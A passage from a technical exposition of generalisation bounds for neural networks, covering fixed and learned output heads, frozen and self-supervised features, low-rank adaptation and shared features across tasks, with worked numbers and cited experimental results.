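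Less noise means a larger cover, but the logarithm of the covering number depends on the noise level σ only through ln(1/σ), so the noise can be extremely small. At σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰, the noise adds about 553 to the logarithm for each weight in the first layer and about 1,105 for each weight in later layers.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compared their bound with four others on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained fully connected networks, starting from one with three hidden layers of 250 units and varying the depth and width. For each bound, they calculated how many examples would be needed for the training loss plus the bound on the generalisation gap to fall to 1, the point at which the bound becomes informative. They did this by imagining the training sample repeated until it was large enough.

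The paper's bound needed the fewest examples, and noise of about 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough for it to beat the others. The bounds based on weight norms, including the spectral one, did worse than those based on the number of weights, even for very wide networks. The oldest norm-based bound was so large that the graph omits it. In a separate test, noise with σ = 0.2 left the accuracy on training and test images almost unchanged.

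The comparison ranks the bounds but does not show that any of them explains the accuracy of these networks. For the starting network, noise of 10⁻²⁴⁰ alone contributes about 250 million to the logarithm of the covering number, so the bound is far from useful with MNIST's 60,000 training images.

Noise this small also has no effect on an ordinary computer. A 64-bit number near 0.5 has a precision of about 10⁻¹⁶, so adding 10⁻²⁴⁰ doesn't change it. If weights have 64 bits, we can instead count the possible networks, which adds 64 ln 2, or about 44, to the logarithm for each weight. Noise of 10⁻²⁴⁰ adds 25 times as much for a weight above the first layer. At σ = 0.2, the noise adds only about 3 for such a weight, although the bound's other logarithmic terms remain.

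## A learned feature map under a fixed head

Sometimes we choose the head g before looking at the training data. It might be a rule such as "output 1 if any feature is 1", a threshold at zero, or a matrix of random numbers that training doesn't change. A guarantee then has to cover only the class g∘Φ, which contains the functions x ↦ g(φ(x)) for every φ in Φ. Depending on the head and the measure of richness, this class may be no richer than Φ or much richer.

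### Features with finitely many values

A fixed g labels each table in only one way, so g∘Φ cannot produce more labelings than Φ produces tables:

Π_{g∘Φ}(m) ≤ Π_Φ(m).

This holds for every g, however irregular, but fixing the head can reduce the bound only slightly. If the head of the network with ten inputs, five threshold units and 61 weights is fixed to a majority vote of the five units, 55 weights remain to be learned. The network can then shatter at most 355 points, compared with the best bound of 384 for a learned head.

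The lower bound is still 40 points. The earlier construction used four units to enclose the points with the rarer label in two thin slabs. Three of these units output 1 on a point in a slab, and two output 1 on any other point. If the rarer label is 1, we set the fifth unit to 0 and the majority vote is correct. If the rarer label is 0, we reverse the outputs of the four units and set the fifth to 1. Points in a slab then get two votes and all others get three, so the majority vote is correct.

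### Thresholds on real-valued features

When each feature map outputs one real number and the head g thresholds it at a fixed t, the VC dimension of g∘Φ is at most the pseudo-dimension of Φ. Suppose g∘Φ shatters m points, and pick one feature map for each of the 2^m labelings. These maps take finitely many values on the points. Let y be the largest value that is below t. Then φ(xᵢ) ≥ t exactly when φ(xᵢ) > y for every chosen map φ, so Φ pseudo-shatters the same points with every level equal to y.

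The bound is a little weaker for a head that changes its output r times along the line, because the label then depends on r comparisons, each from a class whose VC dimension is at most the pseudo-dimension p. For r ≥ 2, the product rule gives a VC dimension below 2rp log₂(er), which is about 10p for a head that outputs 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. The bound gives no guarantee when r is infinite, as it is for a head that outputs the sign of a sine.

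With two real-valued features, even a single fixed linear threshold can give a composed class of infinite VC dimension. Let the first feature be one of the nested functions φ_j from before, which equal j + ½ on the finite set A_j and j elsewhere. Let the second be the constant j + ¼. Each feature's class has pseudo-dimension 1. The fixed head outputs 1 if the first feature is at least the second, so the second feature acts as a learned threshold. The output is 1 exactly on A_j, so the composed class shatters every finite set of natural numbers.

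### The contraction lemma

If the head g is L-Lipschitz and each feature map φ in Φ has one real-valued output, the Rademacher complexity of g∘Φ is at most L times that of Φ. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, credits Meir and Zhang with a simple proof that replaces g(φ(xᵢ)) with Lφ(xᵢ) one input at a time.

Hold all the random signs constant except the first, and let r(φ) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the first sign gives half the largest value, over all pairs φ and φ′, of

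g(φ(x₁)) − g(φ′(x₁)) + r(φ) + r(φ′).

The difference between the first two terms is at most L|φ(x₁) − φ′(x₁)|. Swapping φ and φ′ doesn't change r(φ) + r(φ′), so we can assume φ(x₁) ≥ φ′(x₁) and drop the absolute value. This gives the same average with Lφ(x₁) in place of g(φ(x₁)). We then do the same for x₂ and each remaining point.

The proof needs the same g on both sides of the difference, but g can differ between inputs as long as we fix every g in advance. This lets us include each input's correct label in the loss.

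The lemma also applies to the sine itself, which is 1-Lipschitz, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. On the inputs 2, 4, …, 1,024, the features wx with w between 0 and π have Rademacher complexity of about 161, so the lemma bounds the complexity of sin(wx) by the same amount. That complexity is at most 1, because sin(wx) never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

### Several features

With k features, Maurer proves that

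complexity of g∘Φ ≤ √2·L·(the average over random signs of the largest value of Σᵢⱼ σᵢⱼφⱼ(xᵢ)/n over all φ in Φ),

where φⱼ is the j-th feature and each feature of each input gets its own sign. The proof is the same except for one step. The head's output now changes by up to L times the length of v = φ(x₁) − φ′(x₁), and to turn this length back into random signs we use the fact that it is at most √2 times the average of |σ₁v₁ + … + σₖvₖ|. For v = (1, 1), the length is √2 and the average is 1, so the constant in this step cannot be smaller.

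For Gaussian complexity, the extra factor is unnecessary. Maurer pointed out in the chain-rule paper that a fixed head then contributes only a factor of L, even with several features.

Maurer disproves a simpler version of the bound that uses one sign per input and measures the length of Σσᵢφ(xᵢ). In the counterexample, the inputs are n perpendicular unit vectors, the feature maps are all linear maps that lengthen no vector, and the head outputs the length of its input. For any signs, some map keeps the inputs with sign +1 and sends the rest to zero. The signed sum of the head's outputs is then the number of +1 signs, which averages n/2, while the length of Σσᵢφ(xᵢ) is at most √n for every map. With 10,000 inputs, the average is 5,000 and the length is at most 100.

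The right-hand side of Maurer's inequality is at most √2·L times the sum of the k features' complexities. This bound is exact when the features are chosen independently from k classes, but it can be much too large when one limit applies to all the features together. For example, for linear features whose weights have total length at most B, and inputs of length at most 1, the average on the right-hand side is at most B√(k/n), while summing the features' separate bounds gives kB/√n.

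For some heads, such as the maximum of k features, the output changes by at most s when every feature changes by at most s. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, replace the factor k by √k for these heads, apart from logarithms. They cover each feature separately and multiply the sizes of the covers, so the logarithm of the total grows like k, and Rademacher bounds depend on the square root of that logarithm.

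The rule uses each feature's complexity on the worst possible sample rather than the actual one. An example shows why. Suppose the sample is split into k equal groups, and feature j can be +1 or −1 on group j and is 0 elsewhere. Each feature can fit noise only in its own group, so its complexity on this sample is small. The maximum of the k features can be 0 or 1 on each group independently, so it can fit noise in all k groups. Its complexity is therefore at least k/√8 times that of one feature. For k = 100, that is about 35 times, while √k is only 10.

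### Margins

A threshold at zero is not Lipschitz, so contraction doesn't apply to it directly. The solution is to require a margin as well as the correct sign. For a label y = ±1, the margin of an example is yφ(x). It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is the distance of φ(x) from zero.

The 1/γ-Lipschitz loss from the previous section lies between the classification error and the loss that charges 1 for every margin under γ. Contraction therefore gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for every φ in Φ,

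population error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·(Rademacher complexity of Φ) + √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For linear features with weights and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√n. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the last two terms total 0.24, regardless of the number of input coordinates. With γ = 0.01, their sum exceeds 2. We must choose γ before seeing the data, or enlarge the bound to cover every margin we might choose. Allowing ten candidate margins raises the last term from 0.041 to 0.052.

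Feature maps that stay within 0.001 of the identity can give close inputs every possible labeling under a fixed threshold at 0.0005. But the Rademacher complexity of these maps is only 0.001, so with a margin of γ = 0.01 the middle term of the bound is 0.2. Fitting arbitrary labels this way no longer lowers the bound, because all of those examples lie within 0.01 of the threshold and count as errors.

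Scaling up the features does not help. Doubling φ doubles every margin, but it doubles the complexity too.

With many classes, the fixed head usually picks the class with the highest score, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest of the other scores. If every score changes by at most s, the margin changes by at most 2s, so Foster and Rakhlin's rule applies. For 1,000 classes, the rule multiplies the complexity of one score by about 32, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas adding the complexities of all the scores would multiply it by 1,000.

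### When the feature network absorbs the head

Fixing the head often saves nothing, because the layer below can do the same job. Suppose the feature network ends in a linear layer with matrix A, and let φ stand for everything below that layer. As with a linear head on linear features, a fixed head w then gives the score

w·(Aφ(x)) = (Aᵀw)·φ(x).

If A can be any matrix and w is nonzero, setting A = wvᵀ/‖w‖² makes Aᵀw equal to any chosen vector v. So a single fixed nonzero w yields every linear classifier on φ, and training w as well adds none.

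Limits on the size of the weights don't change this. The matrix above has spectral norm ‖v‖/‖w‖, so if A may have spectral norm up to s, a fixed w of length 1 gives the same scores as all heads of length up to 1. The two classes are identical and therefore have the same complexity under every measure.

With a ReLU between A and the head, A can absorb the size of each head weight but not its sign, because multiplying a ReLU's output by a positive number is the same as multiplying its input by that number. Fixing the head at most doubles the width needed. A fixed head with p weights of +1 and p weights of −1 can reproduce any learned head on p ReLUs, since in each pair of +1 and −1 units we can use the one with the right sign and set the other's output to zero.

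Even when fixing the head reduces the number of trainable weights, it barely lowers the bounds. In the region count for ReLU networks, ten layers of 1,000 weights each gave a sum of 55,000. Fixing the last layer removes a tenth of the trainable weights but lowers the sum only to 54,000.

### Experiments with fixed output layers

Image classifiers lose little accuracy when their last layer is never trained. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) gave each class a fixed weight vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. They scaled the features to length 1 and still trained one overall scale and one constant per class. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on the ImageNet task, which has 1,000 classes.

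| Network | Dataset | Learned head | Fixed head | Share of weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.01% |
| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76% | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.56% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with the fixed head had a smaller generalisation gap, but only because its training error was considerably higher. Its validation accuracy was the same.

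ShuffleNet is the most striking case, since it kept only about 0.86 million trained weights for 1.2 million training images. The VC bound is still far from a useful guarantee, because its first term would be about 1.4 even if there were only two labels and the VC dimension were as low as the number of weights.

Fixing the head worked less well for language. Hoffer and colleagues fixed both the input and output word vectors of a small language model, which made up 89% of its weights. Random perpendicular vectors gave poor results. Vectors from word2vec, a method that learns them from which words occur together, gave a perplexity of 81.2, against 74.1 for the fully trained model (lower is better). A guarantee for a fixed head would cover the word2vec version only if its vectors were learned from text outside the model's training data. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*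 (2026) fixes only the input codes of a model in the 1.7-billion-parameter class and trains the whole output layer.

Later work replaced perpendicular vectors with a simplex, in which all class vectors are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron. *Regular Polytope Networks* (Pernici, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) compared the simplex with two shapes that need fewer features: the orthoplex, which has two opposite vectors on each axis, and the corners of a cube. These are the paper's ImageNet results for ResNet50.

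| Fixed head | Features | Fixed | Learned, same number of features | Weights saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 999 | 74.13% | 73.96% | 0.01% |
| Orthoplex | 500 | 73.71% | 73.67% | 4.01% |
| Cube | 10 | 63.44% | 68.82% | 7.94% |

The simplex saves almost no weights because of absorption. ResNet50 produces 2,048 features, so Pernici and colleagues inserted a trained linear layer to reduce them to 999. That layer has nearly as many weights as the usual head for 1,000 classes. Together with the simplex head, it can also produce every classifier that the usual head can, because a simplex head can give any scores that sum to zero across the classes, and subtracting the average score from every class never changes which is highest. We should therefore expect the equal accuracy. The cube has only ten features for 1,000 classes, which does restrict the classifier and lowers accuracy.

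Neural collapse motivates the choice of a simplex. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather at one point, and these points and the head's weight vectors both form a simplex. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that, if the features are treated as free variables, this arrangement minimises the training loss plus a penalty on large weights and features. In its experiments, a fixed simplex head matched a trained one on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

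Collapse does not explain generalisation. Networks trained by different algorithms all collapsed but had notably different test accuracy, and large enough networks collapsed even on random labels. The margin bound is consistent with this, because wide margins on the training data help only if the feature maps have low complexity.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed simplex speeds up training. Pernici and colleagues report that one ImageNet network with a fixed simplex took 50 epochs (passes through the data) to reach an accuracy that took about 150 with a learned head. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) argue that a fixed simplex does not help in practice, because the network still has to turn its features towards it. They instead rotate the simplex at every step to fit the current features. The head then depends on the training sample, so a guarantee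 for one fixed head no longer applies unless an unrestricted linear layer below the head could absorb the rotation.

Much recent work relaxes the fixed head. *rETF-semiSL* (2025) adds a learned rotation to a simplex head for time series with few labels. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) adds corners to the simplex as new classes arrive. *Toward Optimal Sampling Rate Selection and Unbiased Classification* (2026), on animal activity recognition, adds the scores of a fixed simplex head to those of a trained head to keep rare classes separate. If both heads use the same features, their weighted sum is again an unrestricted linear head, so the simplex affects training but does not change the class of functions the network can compute.

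*XtraLight-MedMamba for Classification of Neoplastic Tubular Adenomas* (2026) uses a fixed head with perpendicular, non-negative weight vectors in a small network for medical images. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies radar images, cites the objection that real networks rarely reach complete neural collapse. It also cites a finding that training the head under an orthogonality constraint leads to collapse faster than fixing the head as a simplex.

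## A trained head on frozen features

Practitioners often download a trained network, leave its feature map φ unchanged and train only a new head g. A generalisation bound then depends on the complexity of the head class G alone, provided that the sample used to train the head had no influence on φ.

### Why the size of the feature network drops out

Suppose φ was trained on other data, so that the head's n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are independent draws from P and independent of φ. We can then treat φ as a fixed function, and the pairs (φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) are independent draws from the distribution of (φ(x), y), where (x, y) is drawn from P. Training the head is therefore an ordinary learning problem whose inputs are feature vectors, and the VC bound applies with D equal to the VC dimension of G.

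The bound does not involve φ. Its failure probability is at most δ for each possible φ, so it's also at most δ on average when φ is the outcome of a random training run.

Many vision transformers output 768 features, and a linear head on them has VC dimension 769. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.75 at n = 10,000, 0.30 at 100,000, 0.11 at a million and 0.04 at 10 million.

The bound exceeds 1 below about 4,400 examples, partly because its constants are loose and partly because a linear head can fit many labelings of a small sample. It can fit any labels on 769 feature vectors in general position, and Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that it can fit exactly half of all labelings of 1,538 such vectors. A perfect fit to a few hundred examples is therefore no evidence that the features suit the task.

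*Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) applies the argument to 50 labelled samples and estimates an excess error of about 0.11. It starts from a bound of order √(k/n) for k features. With n = 50, √(k/n) is 0.14 for a single feature, so the estimate requires a constant below 1. The VC bound above gives 0.75 for one feature.

If the lengths of the feature vectors and of the head's weight vector are limited, the bound does not depend on the number of features, as with linear functions of the inputs. *RG-TTA* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to explain why updating only the head worked better than updating the whole model when time-series models adapted to new data in at most 25 update steps. The bound can explain only part of this result, because it limits the gap between training and test error but not the training error that 25 steps can reach.

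### Richer heads

The argument also applies to nonlinear heads. Suppose the frozen features are k yes/no functions from a class B, and the head can be any function of them. These heads have VC dimension 2^k on the set of all 2^k combinations of feature values, but the frozen features may not produce every combination.

The k features divide the inputs into cells, where two inputs are in the same cell if each feature has the same value on both. Every head gives all inputs in a cell the same label. If the head can be any function of the features, it can label each cell independently, so the VC dimension is the number of non-empty cells.

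For example, k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k−1)/2 cells. Four lines give at most 11 cells, although four yes/no features have 16 possible combinations. With 100 lines there are at most 5,051 cells, compared with about 10^30 combinations.

To count cells for other classes, Alon and colleagues apply Sauer's lemma with the roles of inputs and features swapped. Each input now labels the k features, and the number of cells is the number of different labelings. The dual VC dimension d* of B is the largest number of features from B that can produce all 2^(d*) combinations. For k ≥ d*, the VC dimension of arbitrary heads on k fixed features is at most

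(ek/d*)^(d*).

If B has VC dimension d, then d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Suppose instead that 2^(d+1) features could produce all combinations of output values. Name each feature by a different string of d+1 bits. For each position j, some input xⱼ then gives every feature the value of the j-th bit in its name. On the inputs x₁, …, x_{d+1}, each feature outputs its own name. Every string of d+1 bits is the name of some feature, so B shatters these d+1 points, which contradicts its VC dimension being d.

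The number of cells therefore grows only polynomially in k, but the exponent d* can be large. For halfspaces in R^d, it equals d. In ten dimensions, 100 halfspaces can create about 2 × 10^13 cells, so a guarantee for arbitrary heads would need far more data than anyone has. Alon and colleagues regard their bound for arbitrary heads as purely theoretical.

Even this kind of count does not work for nearest-neighbour heads. A head that copies the label of the nearest training example can fit any labels on distinct feature vectors, so its VC dimension is infinite. *Escaping Parameter Space* instead applies the independence argument twice. It builds the head from 80% of the labelled data, then treats both φ and the head as fixed while measuring the error on the remaining 20%, about 10,000 examples. Only the number of neighbours remains to be chosen, from seven candidates, so the bound needs to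 cover only seven classifiers. With frozen features from DINOv2-L, a vision transformer with 304 million weights, the measured error on CIFAR-10 was 0.9% and the bound was 1.4%.

### Features that contain the training labels

The guarantee can fail if φ depends on the head's training sample. Let φ be the memorising classifier described earlier, which gives the correct label on the training photographs and "no dog" on all others. If the head just outputs this feature, G has one member and VC dimension 0, so with n = 10,000 the VC bound would limit the gap to 0.012. But if 30% of new photographs show a dog, the gap is about 0.30.

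The proof fails where it treats the pairs (φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) as fresh draws. On the training photographs the feature always equals the label, while on new photographs it is always "no dog". Measuring the complexity of G more carefully would not reveal the problem, because a single head has Rademacher complexity zero on any features.

If the training labels leak into even one of 768 features, a linear head can put all its weight on that feature. This is a risk whenever we fine-tune a network on labelled data, freeze it, and then fit a new head to the same data.

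Reusing the sample does little harm if we use it only to choose among finished feature maps. With 1,000 maps, we can apply the bound to each one with δ/1,000 in place of δ, which loosens the bound by only about 0.003 at n = 100,000.

### Fresh data or a larger class

The simplest remedy is to train the head on examples that we did not use to train φ. If we have 100,000 labelled examples and reserve half for a linear head on 768 features, the bound rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and this leaves only the other half for training φ.

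We can also use all the data for both the feature network φ and the head g, and apply a bound for the composed class. This is valid however φ and g depend on the sample, but the bound again depends on the size of the network. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights. Even if its VC dimension were no larger than that, we would need about 3.3 billion examples to get a bound of 0.30.

The boosting method of Alon and colleagues picks yes/no features one at a time until every two training examples with opposite labels differ in at least one feature. Some head can then fit all the training labels. If some weak classifier always has correlation at least γ with the labels, the method needs on the order of (ln n)/γ features.

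The features depend on the sample, but only on a small part of it. If the method trains each feature on s examples, then ks examples determine all k features. There are at most n^(ks) ways to choose them, and for any one choice the other examples are still fresh. Adding up the failure probabilities over all choices gives a population error of order

(ks + VC dimension of the heads on fixed features) · ln n / n,

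apart from a term for the confidence level. Here ks is the price of reusing the data. It can be far smaller than the complexity of the composed class, but for a deep network trained on every example, ks would be at least n and the bound would say nothing.

### Learning the features without labels

Self-supervised learning can also train φ, using a task made from the inputs alone, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated or recognising when two crops come from the same photograph. If φ and the head are trained on different photographs, the independence argument applies as before, and the extra photographs need no labels. But many researchers train both on the same photographs, using the labels only for the head.

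Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, studied this case. Their theorem compares ordinary training with a noisy experiment, in which each label has probability η of being replaced by a random one. We always measure accuracy against the original, correct labels. The gap between training and test accuracy is then at most the sum of three terms, where we count any negative term as zero:

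- the robustness gap, which is the training accuracy without noise minus the training accuracy with noise
- the memorisation gap, which is the noisy experiment's accuracy on all training examples minus its accuracy on the corrupted ones
- the rationality gap, which is the accuracy on the corrupted training examples minus the ordinary test accuracy.

The inequality holds for any training method, because the intermediate accuracies cancel when we add the three differences. The theorem bounds the memorisation gap for features learned without labels. It is at most

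√(C / (2n)) / η,

where C measures the complexity of fitting the head. The complexity of φ does not appear, even though φ comes from the same photographs.

To prove this, Bansal and colleagues consider how the predictions could depend on which labels the noise corrupted. The features do not depend on the labels, so this information can reach the predictions only through the head. If describing the head takes C units of information, the predictions can carry at most C units about the n independent corruptions, or C/n per example on average. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in accuracy between corrupted examples and all examples. We divide by η because only a fraction η of the examples are corrupted (ignoring the chance that a random label is correct).

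Using the head's description length for C gives a weak bound. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with η = 0.05 the bound is below 1 only if C is under 250 nats, or about 360 bits. But a linear head for ten classes on 768 features has 7,690 parameters. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a smaller C, which measures how much information the error on an example gives about the corruption of that example's label. They estimated it by repeating the noisy experiment 20 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for ImageNet, so their bounds are partly empirical.

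These are some of their results with η = 0.05, in percentage points. The first column lists the self-supervised methods and the networks they trained. "Augmented" means the head also trained on randomly altered copies of each image.

| Features | Gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Theorem's bound | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 | 92.0 |
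| CIFAR-10: AMDIM, own encoder | 6.7 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 0 | 70.5 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10: AMDIM, ResNet-101 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0 | 100 | 62.4 |
| ImageNet: SimCLRv2, ResNet-101, augmented | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 47.9 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet: SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 2.8 | not computed | 76.7 |
| ImageNet: PiRL, ResNet-50, augmented | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | not computed | 60.6 |
| ImageNet: BigBiGAN, ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 3.1 | 25.2 | 1.3 | not computed | 50.2 |

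The three measured terms together are close to the true gap, but the theorem's bound on memorisation is much looser. For SimCLRv2 with augmentation, the bound is 47.9 points when the gap is 0.6, and for one set of AMDIM features it gives no information.

The small gaps reflect a real difference from ordinary supervised training. When Bansal and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, heads on self-supervised features fitted only 15% to 25% of them, compared with 10% for guessing. A supervised network can fit all of them, and its memorisation gap is then close to 100 points.

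### Where the assumptions can fail

Even when φ is trained without labels, it can record which photographs were in the sample. Bansal and colleagues give an example of this. They start with good features, few enough that a linear head cannot fit random labels, then change φ to output these features on the training photographs and zeros on everything else. A network with enough weights can do this without labels. The head's training accuracy, memorisation gap and Rademacher complexity stay the same, but the classifier is useless on new photographs.

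This failure appears in the rationality gap. The classifier does better on a training photograph with a wrong label than on a new photograph with no label, since only the training photograph has informative features. The theorem does not bound this gap, and Bansal and colleagues know of no rigorous bound for self-supervised methods. Measuring the gap requires a test set, which would give us the generalisation gap directly.

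A large rationality gap is arguably avoidable. A new photograph can be classified by putting it into the training set with a random label, in place of a random example, then retraining everything and using the new classifier's answer. The photograph is then treated like a corrupted training example, so test accuracy rises by about the size of the rationality gap. This method requires a full training run for every prediction. It also requires training and test images to come from the same distribution, which is not the case with augmentation. In the PiRL results, augmentation lowered the memorisation gap from 8.3 to 1.0 points but raised the rationality gap from 1.7 to 5.0.

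The robustness gap can also hide poor generalisation. A method that generalises badly could be modified to output a constant whenever the labels look noisy. In the noisy experiment it would treat corrupted and clean examples alike, so it would have no memorisation gap. Its rationality gap would also be about zero, so the whole generalisation gap would appear in the robustness term. But for a head that minimises the number of training errors, the robustness gap is at most 2η, or 10 points here, and none of the measured values exceeded 3.2.

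### A small gap with a large error

A bound on the generalisation gap does not determine how low the training error can go. For example, if φ sends every input to the same point, no head can overfit much or classify well. More labelled data cannot bring the test error below that of the best head in G on the frozen features.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 features from two self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and SimCLR, had the same gap of 1.43 points but test accuracies of 67.6% and 82.5%. The nearest-neighbour results in *Escaping Parameter Space* show an even larger difference in accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet had an error of 18.0% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 20.1%. The same network with random weights had an error of 63.3% and a bound of 65.8%. Both bounds are within 2.5 points of the error, although only the trained network's features are of much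 use.

Adding a feature to a linear head cannot raise the lowest error the head can achieve, but it raises the VC dimension by one. The best number of features depends on which effect is larger, and the VC bound can't determine this because it limits only the gap between training and test error.

### How many features to keep

In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) calculated the error itself in a simplified model. The d-dimensional inputs follow a normal distribution with variance λ > 1 in one direction and variance 1 in all others. Principal component analysis finds the k directions in which a set of unlabelled inputs varies most, and these become the features. A linear regression on these features then learns to predict a number from n separate labelled examples, with performance measured by squared error. The formulas become exact as d, k and both sample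 sizes grow in proportion.

Error has three sources besides the noise in a new label. The first is signal that the regression misses because it lies in directions that the features omit or that the labelled data cannot determine. The second arises when the features capture the main direction only partly. The discarded part remains correlated with the features, so their fitted coefficients wrongly include its effect. The third is variance from fitting noise, which for k < n is proportional to (k/n)/(1 − k/n). This factor is 1 at k = n/2 and 9 at k = 0.9n. The variance becomes infinite at k = n and falls again beyond that, a pattern known as double descent.

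The amount of unlabelled data determines whether the first few features are useful. Principal component analysis begins to detect the main direction only with more than d/(λ−1)² unlabelled inputs. With d = 1,000 and λ = 3, this threshold is 250. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is 0.5 at 1,000 inputs and 0.93 at 10,000.

Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes. If unlabelled and labelled data are both scarce, it is best to keep nearly all the directions, because the analysis cannot yet identify which ones matter. If unlabelled data are plentiful but labels are scarce, it is best to keep only a few. With many labels, it is again best to keep nearly all the directions, because the regression can estimate all the weights.

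The formula is simple when unlabelled data are unlimited and both samples have the same main direction. For k < n, the error is then

(σ² + M) / (1 − k/n),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and M is the part of the signal that the k features miss. Suppose d = 1,000, the noise and the total signal both have size 1, and half the signal lies in the main direction. One feature misses the other half, so its error is about 1.5 for any large n. All 1,000 features miss nothing, but their error is 2.0 with 2,000 labelled examples and 1.11 with 10,000. One feature is therefore better in the first case and all 1,000 in the second.

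The two choices are equal at 3,000 labelled examples. In general, the switch comes at

n = d · (1 + 1/(Sq)),

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and q is the share of the signal outside the main direction. If the signal is ten times stronger, the switch comes at 1,200 examples. If only a tenth of it lies outside the main direction, the switch comes at 11,000.

Language models showed a similar pattern. Njaradi and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, reduced their features by principal component analysis, and trained linear heads to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, the models with longer pretraining did best with fewer features. With much larger labelled sets, more features were always better. But with about 100 sentences, the best number of features was also high, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match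 between the task and the main directions of the features.

Reusing the labelled data to choose k loosens the guarantee only slightly, because 768 features in a fixed order allow only 768 choices of k. The same is true of reusing the data to choose among finished feature maps.

### Low-rank updates to a frozen network

Frozen features may lack what a task needs, and fine-tuning every weight brings back the complexity of the whole network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that leaves a weight matrix W₀ inside the network unchanged and adds a trainable matrix T = UVᵀ, where U and V have only a few columns. If we adapt a single layer, the layers below it form a frozen feature map and those above it form a fixed head.

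Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, bound the gap for such updates. Let h₁, …, hₙ be the frozen inputs to the adapted layer on the n training examples. Limit the trace norm of T, which is the sum of its singular values, to at most τ. The Rademacher complexity of the losses is then at most

(√2 · L · τ / n) · (the average spectral norm of σ₁h₁ᵀ + … + σₙhₙᵀ),

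where each σᵢ is a column of random signs, one for each output of the layer, and L limits how much a change in the layer's output can change the loss.

The proof first applies Maurer's contraction inequality for several features, which replaces the fixed upper layers by the factor √2·L. This leaves the largest correlation between the random signs and the outputs Thᵢ. For matrices T with trace norm at most τ, this correlation equals τ times the spectral norm in the bound.

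The complexity depends on the geometry of the frozen features, though neither the rank of T nor its number of weights appears in it. Suppose the layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and every hᵢ has length 1. If the hᵢ spread evenly over all directions, the spectral norm is about 2√n. If they all point in the same direction, it is about √(768n), or nearly 28√n. The complexity shrinks like 1/√n in both cases, but the second needs almost 200 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

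Like the bound for a frozen network with a new head, this bound requires that the pretrained weights not depend on the fine-tuning sample and that we fix τ in advance. The factor L can also be very large, because it covers all the layers above the update. If we adapt several layers, an update in one changes the inputs to those above it, so these inputs are no longer frozen. The bound then includes extra factors for how much such changes can grow as they pass through the layers above.

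## Many heads on one learned feature map

If we have data for several related tasks, we can learn one feature map φ from all of it and give each task its own head. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, give the example of recognising each user's friends in their photographs. The same facial features can serve every user, but each user has different friends and so needs a different head.

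Suppose there are t tasks with n examples each. The shared class contains every function that maps a task number j and an input x to gⱼ(φ(x)), where φ is in Φ and the heads g₁, …, g_t are in G.

The product rule extends directly to this class. On all nt inputs together, Φ can produce at most Π_Φ(nt) tables of features. Once we pick a table, each head labels only the n rows of its own task, in at most Π_G(n) ways. The shared class therefore produces at most

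Π_Φ(nt) · Π_G(n)^t

labelings. If we put this count into the bound based on the number of labelings, the generalisation gap, averaged over the tasks, is at most

√(2 · [ln Π_Φ(nt)/(nt) + ln Π_G(n)/n]),

plus a small term for the confidence level. The examples now come from t different distributions, but the proof needs them only to be independent. The cost of learning φ is divided by the total number of examples, while the cost of a head is divided by the number of examples for its own task. Adding tasks therefore reduces the first cost but not the second.

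For example, suppose φ consists of ten threshold units on 1,000 inputs, the heads are halfspaces, and each task has 10,000 examples. These are the bounds with 95% confidence.

| Tasks | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.420 |
| 1,000 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 |

With more and more tasks, the bound approaches 0.131, which is the cost of the heads alone.

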